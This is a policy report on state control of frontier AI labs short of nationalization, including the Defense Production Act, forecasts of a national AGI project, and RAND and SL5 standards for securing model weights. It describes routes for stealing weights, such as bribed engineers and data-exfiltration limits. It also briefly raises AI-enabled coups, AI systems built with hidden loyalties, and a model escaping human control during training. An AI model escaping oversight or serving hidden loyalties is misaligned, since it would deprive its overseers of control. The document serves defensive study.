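# State involvement in AI labs short of nationalization

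## What lies between private AI labs and nationalized ones?

Governments can gain influence over the companies that build the most capable AI systems without taking those companies over. A government can test a company's models before release, set rules for how the company secures them, buy some of its shares, supply it with computing power on conditions, or order it to serve the state ahead of other customers. A company subject to such measures falls between a private one, which answers to its owners and to ordinary law, and one that the state runs. People who work on AI policy disagree about how much these measures can improve safety, and about whether they hold off a takeover or prepare for one.

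A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files has the model, without needing the lab's staff or consent. Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity that labs use to train and run their models. It is much harder to hide or move than weights, and labs rent much of it from cloud companies, so a government can try to influence a lab through the companies that supply its compute.

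### Owning a lab and controlling it

Nationalization means that the state takes ownership of a company, or takes such complete control that its owners and managers no longer decide what it does. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big American mortgage companies, are examples of the second kind. In 2008 the federal government put both under a regulator's control and replaced their chief executives. Investors went on trading the shares, but shareholders had no say in how the companies were run.

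A government can also own part of a company without controlling it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes that a public wealth fund hold a few percent of a lab, with the voting rights capped or suspended. The public would share in the profits, and the managers would run the company as before.

Control without any ownership is more common. Private investors own Lockheed Martin, yet it cannot sell a fighter jet abroad without the US government's approval. The Chinese government has broader control over its AI companies, which it can steer through model registration, procurement, data rules and the allocation of compute. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in The Cairo Review, argues that Beijing therefore has little need to seize them. Seizing a lab could even backfire if its best researchers left, because it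 would then fall behind however much state compute it had.

The same essay suggests dropping the word "nationalization" for most purposes and asking instead who has custody of a model, who may release it, who may use it, and who makes the final decision when the parties disagree. This seems right, and it makes the middle ground easier to see. A takeover moves all of these powers to the state at once, while lesser tools move only one, often for a narrow class of decisions.

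### Two forecasts from 2024

In 2024, AI-governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke named this middle ground "soft nationalization," in which government control over the labs grows step by step while ownership stays private. They catalog the policy levers and predict how the US government will use them.

The catalog has thirteen sets of levers, in four groups that cover management, operations, security and finance. Within each set, the levers run from mild to severe. Limits on development start with a duty to report large training runs, then move to government approval before such a run begins, a license that the lab must keep renewing, and finally an outright ban. Oversight starts with data feeds and ends with officials stationed permanently in the lab, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. Under shareholding, Cheng and Katzke list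 a minority stake of perhaps 10 to 25 percent first, then a golden share (a special share that carries a veto), then a majority stake, then a full buyout. A full buyout is nationalization, so the catalog includes nationalization itself as well as measures short of it.

Cheng and Katzke predict that Washington will use these measures one after another as its security worries grow. They reason that private American labs lead the field, that the labs' systems will matter for war and espionage, and that the US government treats technological superiority as a top priority, so it will want a growing say in what the labs do. They expect it to stop short of a takeover because lesser measures will usually be enough. A takeover would also remove the competition that helped produce the American lead, hurt the shareholders of some of the world's largest companies, and start an enormous legal and political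 fight. They still consider it possible as a last resort.

Three invented scenarios show what they have in mind:

- In the mildest, foreign governments lure away American researchers in 2027. Washington restricts the travel of key staff and places liaisons in the labs.
- In the second, set in 2029, China pulls ahead in autonomous weapons. Washington demands security clearances for lab employees, permits for advanced chips and seats on the labs' boards.
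- In the third, set in 2035, a biotech startup's model turns out to make bioweapons easy to design. The government buys the whole company and bans private research of that kind.

Cheng and Katzke say they are describing this process without endorsing it. They do not recommend any of the levers or argue that AI should be treated as a national security matter. In their account, a government seeking superiority will avoid measures that slow American research unless rivals such as China accept limits too. Washington could therefore gain a great deal of control over the labs and use it to speed them up rather than make them more cautious.

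One problem with the account is that the term is very broad. The catalog includes both a one-off government contract and a government-appointed chief executive, though most people would simply call the contract procurement. Ordinary industries are also heavily regulated without anyone thinking of them as half nationalized. A more serious problem is that the case against a full takeover rests mainly on its cost, and the cost a government will accept depends on how frightened it is. Officials who came to believe that a lab was about to build something decisive in war would probably find a way around the shareholders and the lawsuits. The third scenario already allows for this with a small company. The catalog alone also can't show whether each step leads to the next.

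Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a more abrupt change in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expected the United States to have some form of state AGI project by 2027 or 2028, meaning a single government-run effort to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In his scenario, AI capabilities first make a few startling jumps. Scientists and officials then come to agree that AGI is close, perhaps partly because of a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs. The labs "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

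Aschenbrenner dismisses most of the policy tools between private labs and nationalized ones. He considers licensing and safety standards a category error, because he expects the decisive period to resemble a war, with hard choices every week on ambiguous evidence, and he doubts that a regulator could keep up. Like Cheng and Katzke, he says his main claim is descriptive, but he is much less neutral than they are and also calls the project the only sane option.

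The two forecasts differ mainly over consolidation and speed, and less over ownership than the terms "soft" and "hard" nationalization suggest. Cheng and Katzke expect several companies to survive under tightening control, while Aschenbrenner expects one project and a sudden change. Aschenbrenner does not insist that the state buy anything. He imagines a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government. He notes that this would be very private by the standards of weapons of mass destruction, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons may never possess a finished one.

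Neither forecast period has ended. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the blogger Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's predictions as of May 21, 2026, and found that many of the technical ones had held up but most of the political ones had not. The labs had not merged, and Congress had not approved the trillions of dollars he predicted. This counts against him only a little, because his deadline was still more than half a year away.

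### What each tool gives the state

The most useful way to group the tools is by what the government gets from them: information, a veto, money (or the influence that comes with spending it), voting power, or the power to give orders.

| The state gets | Tool | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Reporting duties | The lab must tell the government about such things as large training runs, test results and accidents. |
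| Information | Pre-release review | Government testers, in the US mainly at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine a model before the public can use it. |
| Information | Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors work inside the lab with access close to an employee's. |
| A veto | Golden share | A special share lets the government block listed decisions, whatever fraction of the company it owns. |
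| A veto | Charity and corporate law | A state attorney general can oppose a deal that would divert a nonprofit's property from its stated purpose. |
| Money | Non-voting equity stake | The government owns part of the company and shares in its gains. |
| Money | Public compute | The government supplies chips and data-center time and attaches conditions to their use. |
| Votes | Voting equity stake | The government votes at shareholder meetings in proportion to its shares and may get a board seat. |
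| Command | Mandatory security standard | The law obliges the lab to protect its weights against attackers of a stated strength. |
| Command | Defense Production Act | The president can make a company accept a government contract and fill it first. |

A small change in the terms can move a tool from one row to another. Pre-release review gives the government information when it is voluntary and a veto when labs need its approval to release. A 5 percent stake without votes brings in money, but a 51 percent stake with votes gives the government command. The tools also depend on each other. An evaluator who finds something alarming cannot stop a model unless somebody has the authority to act on the finding, and a veto is little use to an official who doesn't know what the lab is doing.

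### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act is the strongest of these tools already in US law, though people often overstate the powers it grants. Congress passed it in 1950 for the Korean War, and three of its seven original titles remain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III lets the president offer loans, purchase commitments and other aid to expand production. Title VII allows the president to obtain information from businesses, form agreements with industry and block certain corporate transactions. President Biden used the Act in a 2023 executive order that required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government.

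According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I requires the president to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. It is not obvious how a trained model fits that language. Rozenshtein (2026), a legal analysis in *Lawfare*, concludes that the answer depends on what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities could help either side. An order to serve the Pentagon before other customers looks a lot like the contracts the Act was written for, while an order to retrain a model or remove its restrictions is harder to fit into the statute.

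The Defense Production Act no longer lets the president seize anything, so a president who wanted to take over a lab would need another law. Title II once allowed the president to requisition materials, property and facilities (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Production Act*), but it lapsed on June 30, 1953 (Nicastro, congressional testimony, 2024).

Most of what remains of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it, and it lapsed for some weeks in late 2025. Congress revived it that November, at first only until January 30, 2026. By August 2026 the expiry date had moved to September 30. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its draft stopgap spending law, and President Trump invoked the Act again on October 22, for oil production, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.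 A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April would let presidents use Title I only in a declared emergency or disaster.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

Before 2026, state control of AI labs was mostly a subject for scenario writers. In February the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of what it could do in cyberattacks. A June executive order set up a voluntary process for giving the government early access to new models, and the government temporarily restricted access to another Anthropic model, Fable 5. By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, which Kalash took as a sign that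 nationalization in the loose sense had already begun. These steps stopped short of a takeover, but they forced officials and companies to argue over who may decide what a model is for and when it is released. The Cairo Review found no settled procedure for resolving such a disagreement. It also cited a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that lists "potential nationalization" among the possible responses to artificial superintelligence, and read this as early contingency planning.

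## What would a state takeover gain for safety, and what would it endanger?

Senator Blackburn's draft bill only lists nationalization as a possibility, but some people now call for it outright. Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Adam Thierer takes the opposite side in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that every major new technology brings calls for political control, always in the name of safety, security or jobs.

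The safety case for a takeover is that a state might perform four functions better than a company: protecting model weights from theft, monitoring what happens inside the lab, stopping a dangerous model, and ending racing between labs. But a takeover could also concentrate power in an executive with few checks, push rival states to race harder, deprive the field of competition and skilled staff, and leave the public knowing less about the work. A measure short of a takeover does well if it performs a good part of at least one of the four safety functions and brings little of the danger.

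A state could take over three labs and leave them competing, but much of the writing on this question assumes that it would also merge them into one project. Some of the benefits and dangers therefore come from the merger, not from state control.

### What a state might do better

A state takeover could better protect model weights from theft. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a private company probably could not keep its weights safe once stealing them became the top priority of Chinese intelligence. A government can vet staff far more thoroughly, monitor them constantly, make them work in rooms built for handling secrets, and physically guard the data centers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that labs may be unable to stop theft by determined states without government assistance. But that finding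 only supports assistance, which a government can give without owning the labs.

Merging the labs would leave fewer security systems to attack. But *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, points out that a single project would also be a more valuable target and might attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, it could even have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller labs combined. Forethought expects a merger to make theft harder but give China a stronger motive to attempt it. On that view, a merger would do more to keep model weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China.

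Outsiders have trouble seeing inside a lab because they depend on what the lab shows them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists ways a company could make a dangerous model look harmless. The company could put little effort into drawing out the model's abilities, give outside testers a weaker version, skip a relevant test, or leave out a result. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI development.

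A government that ran the lab could make reporting part of everyone's job. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether centralizing is wise, sketches a system in which technical staff would report to the project's leaders at fixed intervals, whenever training scaled up by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a prepared list. By comparison, Biden's 2023 order never told companies which tests to run. For emergencies, the project could copy CRITIC, the government's channel for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

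Government staff can hide bad news too, especially in a project that everyone wants to succeed. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the project's incentives to favor people who play down risks, so proposes an internal audit team and a way to dissent anonymously. The gain in visibility therefore comes partly from ownership and partly from reporting rules that a legislature could also impose on private labs.

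Any lab can stop its own model, but doing so puts it at a disadvantage while its competitors carry on. In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was pulling ahead. A single government project could set one list of pause thresholds without the risk that a domestic competitor would ignore them.

In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, a junior engineer could halt a training run at once, but the longer the pause lasted, the more senior the approval it would need. The president could also order a halt. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve each major step by a supermajority: starting to train a model, moving on to later stages of training, using the model inside the project, and giving it access to more systems. These checkpoints come well before any public release because someone could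 steal a model while staff were using it internally, or it could escape human control during training.

Because labs are racing, one that stops falls behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes labs that want, or claim to want, to go slower and spend more on safety, but cannot because the others would overtake them. They can't easily agree to slow down together either. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), labs worry that cooperating would attract antitrust regulators' attention. A state can bind all the labs at once, and a merged project has no domestic competitor. Aschenbrenner wants the West to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, which works only if every Western lab slows down together.

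Lab leaders have started to make the same argument, though they ask for laws, not a takeover. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggested at the end of November 2026 that the government should have the authority to block training or releases. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks. A lab can evidently slow down a little by itself, but six weeks is short if a safety problem takes years to solve.

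Forethought doubts that a merger would reduce racing as much as it first appears to. Teams inside one project might still race each other, and regulation could restrain several separate labs. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because it gives labs a reason to look for flaws in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

### What it would endanger

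Forethought worries most about the concentration of power. A single project would have more resources than any one lab now has, and no competitor would have the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also be closer to the White House, because the fewer projects there are, the more of the government's attention each one gets.

At the extreme, a state takeover could make a coup easier. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and so no longer need human supporters. The heads of an AI project could also build systems with hidden loyalties. If the takeover left only one project, fewer independent experts would be able to find them.

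Aschenbrenner answers that a private chief executive with superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) might be able to overthrow the government too. He would rather trust institutions that have checked government power for centuries, and he points to courts, the constitution, and generals who refuse illegal orders. He adds that the labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

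Aschenbrenner's point about the labs is fair, but his argument for relying on old institutions depends on having people who can refuse unlawful orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces people in government, there may be nobody left to refuse such orders or stall. The institutions could therefore fail in the case he needs them for. Keeping the labs private doesn't remove the danger either. Barnett and Scher doubt that having many developers would spread power widely, since a few companies could still grow enormously rich and someone could still use extortion to seize control.

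A takeover might also intensify the race with China. Barnett and Scher expect other countries to see a US national project as a Manhattan Project for AI, aimed at building weapons against them. China might then speed up its own work or threaten to sabotage the US project. Private companies selling products look less like a military threat, even if their models are just as capable.

Forethought finds the effect harder to predict. Pooling all Western compute could lengthen the American lead, and a longer lead would give the US more room to slow down later. But China could pool its compute too, bureaucracy could slow the American project, and China might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan. If the government had created the project to beat China, pausing it would also be politically difficult, even with a comfortable lead and the power to stop.

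Ending competition would probably also reduce the rest of the world's access to advanced AI, because a single project would face little of the pressure that leads competing labs to sell better models sooner and for less money. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that a government with only one capable AI vendor has no leverage over it. If the state owned that vendor, it could give orders, but it would still have no alternative if the project went wrong. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly argues that central authority can prevent catastrophes, but that too much of it creates a single point of failure.

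Skilled staff might leave, as the Cairo Review essay warned. Aschenbrenner himself says that good security would require "reduced freedom to leave" for core researchers, along with the vetting and monitoring. Some people would accept this out of patriotism and others would resign before the rules took effect, but no one knows how many would do each. Someone who wants AI development to slow down might count the departures and the bureaucracy as benefits, unless those staff went to a less careful country.

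The public would probably know less about a government project than it knows about the labs now. Companies keep many secrets too, but leaking classified information is a crime, while breaking a company's confidence is usually a civil matter. If the project ran under a defense contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could investigate it and send findings to Congress twice a year. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that those findings must become public within 60 days, except for anything whose release might threaten national security. That exception could cover most of what the public would want to know about the project.

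Whistleblowers would not reliably fill the gap. The law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger," but that is hard to prove when experts disagree about how dangerous a model is. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. Many other scientists on the project disagreed with their recommendations, and secrecy kept the public out of the debate.

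### One project or several

Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralizing AI development in a single project would be good or bad, but guesses that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. The answer depends mainly on whether anything could enforce the checks on the project once it had become extremely powerful. Its founders could let many companies adapt and resell its models, or forbid it to lobby politicians and invest in media companies, but the people in charge could later drop these policies. Competing labs, by contrast, have to keep selling good models to survive, whatever their leaders prefer.

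Forethought would change its mind if the government could secure one project but not several, if regulation could not restrain racing between private labs, if China would not speed up much in response, or if someone designed checks that a powerful project could not easily escape. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) below 10 percent, but says that many people put it higher. The higher that chance, the more it might be worth risking a concentration of power to avoid catastrophe.

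Barnett and Scher are far more pessimistic about misalignment, and they still reject a national project. They compare four scenarios:

| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Authoritarian or other harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt AI together, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private labs with light government involvement | High | High | Mid | Mid |
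| Countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

On these ratings, a national project is better than lightly governed private labs only at preventing misuse, and it is worse on war and lock-in. But the ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgments, and they apply to a project that races to build superhuman AI and use it to dominate other countries. A government that took over the labs to slow them down would presumably do better on loss of control. The table also has no row for private labs under strict government control, so it leaves out the comparison that matters most for measures short of a takeover.

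Forethought disagrees with people who think the debate is moot because rising costs will leave only one project anyway. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Governments will want heavy involvement, but they can get it through defense contracts and partnerships with several companies.

### The power to stop is also the power to direct

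Some of the benefits and dangers of a state takeover have the same cause. An official who can order a lab's staff to stop a training run can also order them to restart it or train the model for another purpose. Security clearance requirements that keep spies out also prevent the public from seeing the lab's work. Merging labs to end the race between them removes competitors who might have exposed abuse.

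Hastings-Woodhouse tries to separate stopping from directing by limiting the expert board to questions of technical safety, while other officials decide how to use the models. But she acknowledges in a footnote that the two can't be clearly separated, because fear of falling behind a rival could affect how much risk the board accepts. Barnett and Scher's preferred solution has the same problem. A long halt would need central control of compute, which they say carries a major risk of authoritarian control.

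Partial tools are attractive because an official who can block a release but cannot order one has some power to stop a model and much less power to direct it. Forethought suggests, for example, that several labs could stay independent but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. The government could also require strong security at each lab. The labs would still compete, and no single official would command them all.

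The same limits could make these tools too weak. An official who can only block public releases can do nothing about a model that is already dangerous inside the lab. A broader veto helps, but a government that must approve every large training run can demand favors in return, which brings back some of the dangers of a takeover without any change of ownership. Aschenbrenner's objection about speed also applies, because an official with narrow powers may have to ask for wider ones when there is little time to wait for them.

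Waiting also carries risks. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread, algorithms improve and developers release dangerous models. A takeover would come too late if the weights were already public. Because nobody may be able to tell when governments have lost this ability, he recommends that they adopt measures now that cost relatively little and keep restraint possible.

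## What would a mandatory security standard require of a lab?

To write a mandatory security standard, a legislature has to say how much protection for model weights is enough. People in the field use the scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and 6 government security specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Some are ordinary hacking, such as breaking in through software that nobody has updated. In others, the thief bribes an employee, tampers with equipment before the lab buys it, or picks up electrical signals that leak from the hardware. The most extreme is a military takeover of the building. On the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers broke into data centers across the country. Other methods are cheap. Anyone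 can buy a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker control of a computer.

A thief needs only one of these routes to work. Excellent defenses against hackers don't help if a guard takes bribes, or if a second copy of the weights is on a poorly protected server.

The experts estimated how likely different kinds of attacker were to succeed with each route, and RAND built its five security levels from those estimates. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

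| Level | Attackers the lab should be able to stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | No direct reading of the weights, regular staff screening |
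| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, no phones near the machines |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND is less confident about SL5 than about the lower levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop the attackers that level is meant for, but only that someone "could plausibly" claim this for SL5. The experts mostly agreed about what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also warns that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a legislature could not simply copy them into law.

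### Stopping a bribed employee

At SL1, only relevant groups of employees have access to a model's weights. If a rival pays an engineer in one of those groups to copy the weights, little prevents it, though the lab may later identify the engineer from the log.

At SL2, the lab keeps weights off laptops, searches its network for stray copies, and makes staff use a physical security key for every sensitive action. It also records those actions in a log that nobody can edit. These measures make an engineer who tries to steal the weights more likely to get caught, but the engineer can probably still take them. RAND does not include insiders among the threats SL2 addresses, and calls them one of the biggest risks for a lab at that level.

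SL3 is the first level that tries to stop the engineer. Even authorized staff can no longer read the weights directly, and RAND offers three ways for them to keep working:

- They can use functions that the security team has checked, such as sending the model text and getting text back.
- They can run any code they like on a machine that lets out very little data.
- They can work freely with the weights in a room with no network connection, which no storage device may enter or leave.

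The second option includes a limit on outgoing data. RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take out 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need more than 80 years to smuggle out a model of 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). But a thief might need only a compressed copy or part of the model, so RAND advises labs to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller. That cuts the time to about eight years. RAND also wants a hard limit on the number of accounts, and gives 50 as an example. A thief who controlled all 50 could take the compressed model in two months, so the data limit protects much better against one bribed engineer than against a spy who controls the lab's account system.

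At SL3, copying the full weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive, and at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. An engineer trying to steal the weights therefore needs accomplices or a flaw in the software. The lab checks every employee's background and, every six months, screens those with access to the weights.

An intelligence service might recruit accomplices or find a flaw in the software that limits how much data can leave. RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) therefore enforces that limit in hardware, for example with cables that can carry only so much data. Total output each year may not exceed a small share of the weights' size, and RAND suggests 5 percent. Changes to the code that controls access must wait at least 24 hours, so that colleagues have time to notice a malicious one. Two people acting together still need further approval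 to reach the machines.

RAND offers two designs for SL5. The first keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, where several people must approve anything that leaves. Up to 50 gigabytes can leave each month, which over a year adds up to more than half of a 1-terabyte model, so the lab relies heavily on those reviews. The second keeps the weights inside tamperproof hardware that can run the model or train it further but cannot output the weights, so even if the whole staff conspired, they could not simply copy the file. RAND considers this design far more robust, but hardware makers would first have to develop such devices for AI.

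An engineer might also sell the know-how behind the models, which is in source code, documents and people's heads. An employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which RAND published in July 2026, lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting it.

A rival may not need an employee's help or a copy of the weights to gain some of a model's abilities. It can train its own model on the other model's answers, which is called distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the three US agencies said that six Chinese AI companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. SL3 includes detecting and blocking suspicious queries, but a lab that sells access to a model has to let strangers query it.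 A standard that covers only weights would leave much of this problem unsolved.

### Writing a specification for SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to make it achievable. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, participants include decision-makers from AI labs, national security leaders, data center operators and chip providers. The group wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of choosing to.

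*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), first released as a draft in March, describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to spend on a single operation. The standard starts with the measures that take longest to put in place, such as constructing buildings and getting chip makers to redesign their products.

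The draft puts all the lab's sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. That network contains smaller zones, called "weight enclaves," that hold the model's weights. Staff may not write and run code interactively in an enclave, and may run only programs that have been tested and digitally signed. Each enclave has to fit within one site, and the connections out of it are too slow to carry the weights. Staff must use encrypted storage devices to carry large amounts of data between enclaves.

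The buildings follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence, with shielding that keeps radio signals from leaking out, no wireless devices, and windows only where safety codes require them. Everyone enters through a pair of interlocking doors, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A bribed engineer would therefore have to work beside a colleague who has passed the strictest vetting.

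The draft is mainly for a lab that is close to automating its AI research. In its 2024 report, RAND assumed that a lab needs to keep its models online for customers, and said that off-the-shelf tools can't defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable models to do more and more of their work inside the lab, and a model used that way can stay off the internet. A law that required SL5 for every model on sale would be much harder to satisfy.

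Two gaps are especially difficult for a lab to close by itself. Chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from their security claims, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of their protection. Private background checks may be too weak to find a foreign agent. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether labs will need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers to vet staff properly. If they do, a legislature that required labs to meet SL5 would also have to commit the government to helping them reach it.

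Work on the draft continues. According to a staff biography at MATS, a research training program, the SL5 team is building mock data centers with frontier labs. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach that level.

Work on lower security levels is further along. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against 31 of the more feasible attack routes. RAND adapted the controls from a catalog published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, and the SL5 draft builds on the same catalog. RAND designed them so that a lab could put them in place within 6 to 12 months. A legislature that wanted a binding standard soon would find SL3 much easier to write into law than SL5.

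### How secure the labs are now

Outsiders find it hard to tell which level a lab has reached. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said that labs do not publish their level. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected the practice to fade. RAND rules out this practice at SL2 and above, so any lab that allowed it fell short of SL2 on that point.

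RAND wrote in its July 2026 report that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels for protecting know-how. This cautious estimate of industry practice doesn't replace an inspection of each lab.

Labs state their security intentions in their own policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies and finds that they commonly include protecting model weights. Companies usually promise stronger security once a model reaches a certain level of capability, but they choose the thresholds and the protections themselves and can revise both.

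In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to protect its more dangerous models against most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. But it excluded "sophisticated insiders," meaning staff who had, or could request, lasting access to systems that process the weights. The bribed engineer would probably be one of them. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop that person, so a reader who took the two standards as equivalent would overestimate the protection Anthropic promised.

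An outside check would have to test a lab's defenses as well as read its policies. At SL3, RAND recommends hiring an elite team to attack the lab, with generous funding, full access to the system's design and code, and employee credentials so that the team can act as an insider. At SL4, the lab would also have people try to smuggle the weights out from inside the secure environment. The results would be much better evidence of a lab's security level than its published commitments, although the lab would have good reason to keep the details secret.

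### A duty to publish a plan and a duty to reach a level

Current American state law mostly requires a plan. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework breaks the law, and the state attorney general can seek penalties. But SB 53 doesn't specify a level of security, so a lab can comply by following a framework that promises little.

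The duty to report incidents leaves a gap too. SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and kept them for later, that clause would not require the lab to report the theft.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and takes much the same approach. Developers must publish a framework that covers cybersecurity and follow it. Neither state gives labs a target such as SL3.

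The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The act doesn't define "adequate," but the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is more specific. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop and take measures that meet that goal. The list must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, which are roughly the attackers SL3 covers.

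The code also calls for more than common practice. It includes a commitment to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as going "beyond best practice" (quoted in METR's 2025 template for company safety frameworks). This standard could push labs to improve as the field learns more, but it is vague, and a company and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a given data center meets it.

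The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026 and sent requests for information that month. A company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine. The answers can show the Commission what a lab is doing, but they do not make the lab more secure unless the Commission follows up.

The law might instead require labs to reach a set security level. For example, any model able to give serious help with a biological weapon might need SL3 protection before staff start using it, and an approved outside team might have to test that protection every year. A lab that failed would have to fix the problem or stop using the model. Legislators would need to decide which capabilities trigger the duty and who does the testing. In its study of other high-risk industries, RAND treats verification as a basic element of security regimes.

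They would also have to decide what counts as reaching a level. RAND defines each level by the attackers a lab can stop, which nobody can observe directly. Most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, so a lab with no known thefts may have missed one. A regulator can more easily check a list of controls, but a lab might then meet the list and neglect a weakness that isn't on it. The most sensible rule would probably require both the controls and a realistic test attack by outsiders, and would let the regulator update the list without a new law.

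### The cost in money and research speed

RAND gives no total price for any security level, but its staffing figures give a rough idea of the cost. At SL3, a lab needs a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of its workforce, whichever is larger. At SL4, the team grows to about 100, at least ten of them with direct experience of attacks by capable states. A company that spends billions on computing can afford these salaries. New buildings and redesigned chips would cost much more, and so might the lost research time.

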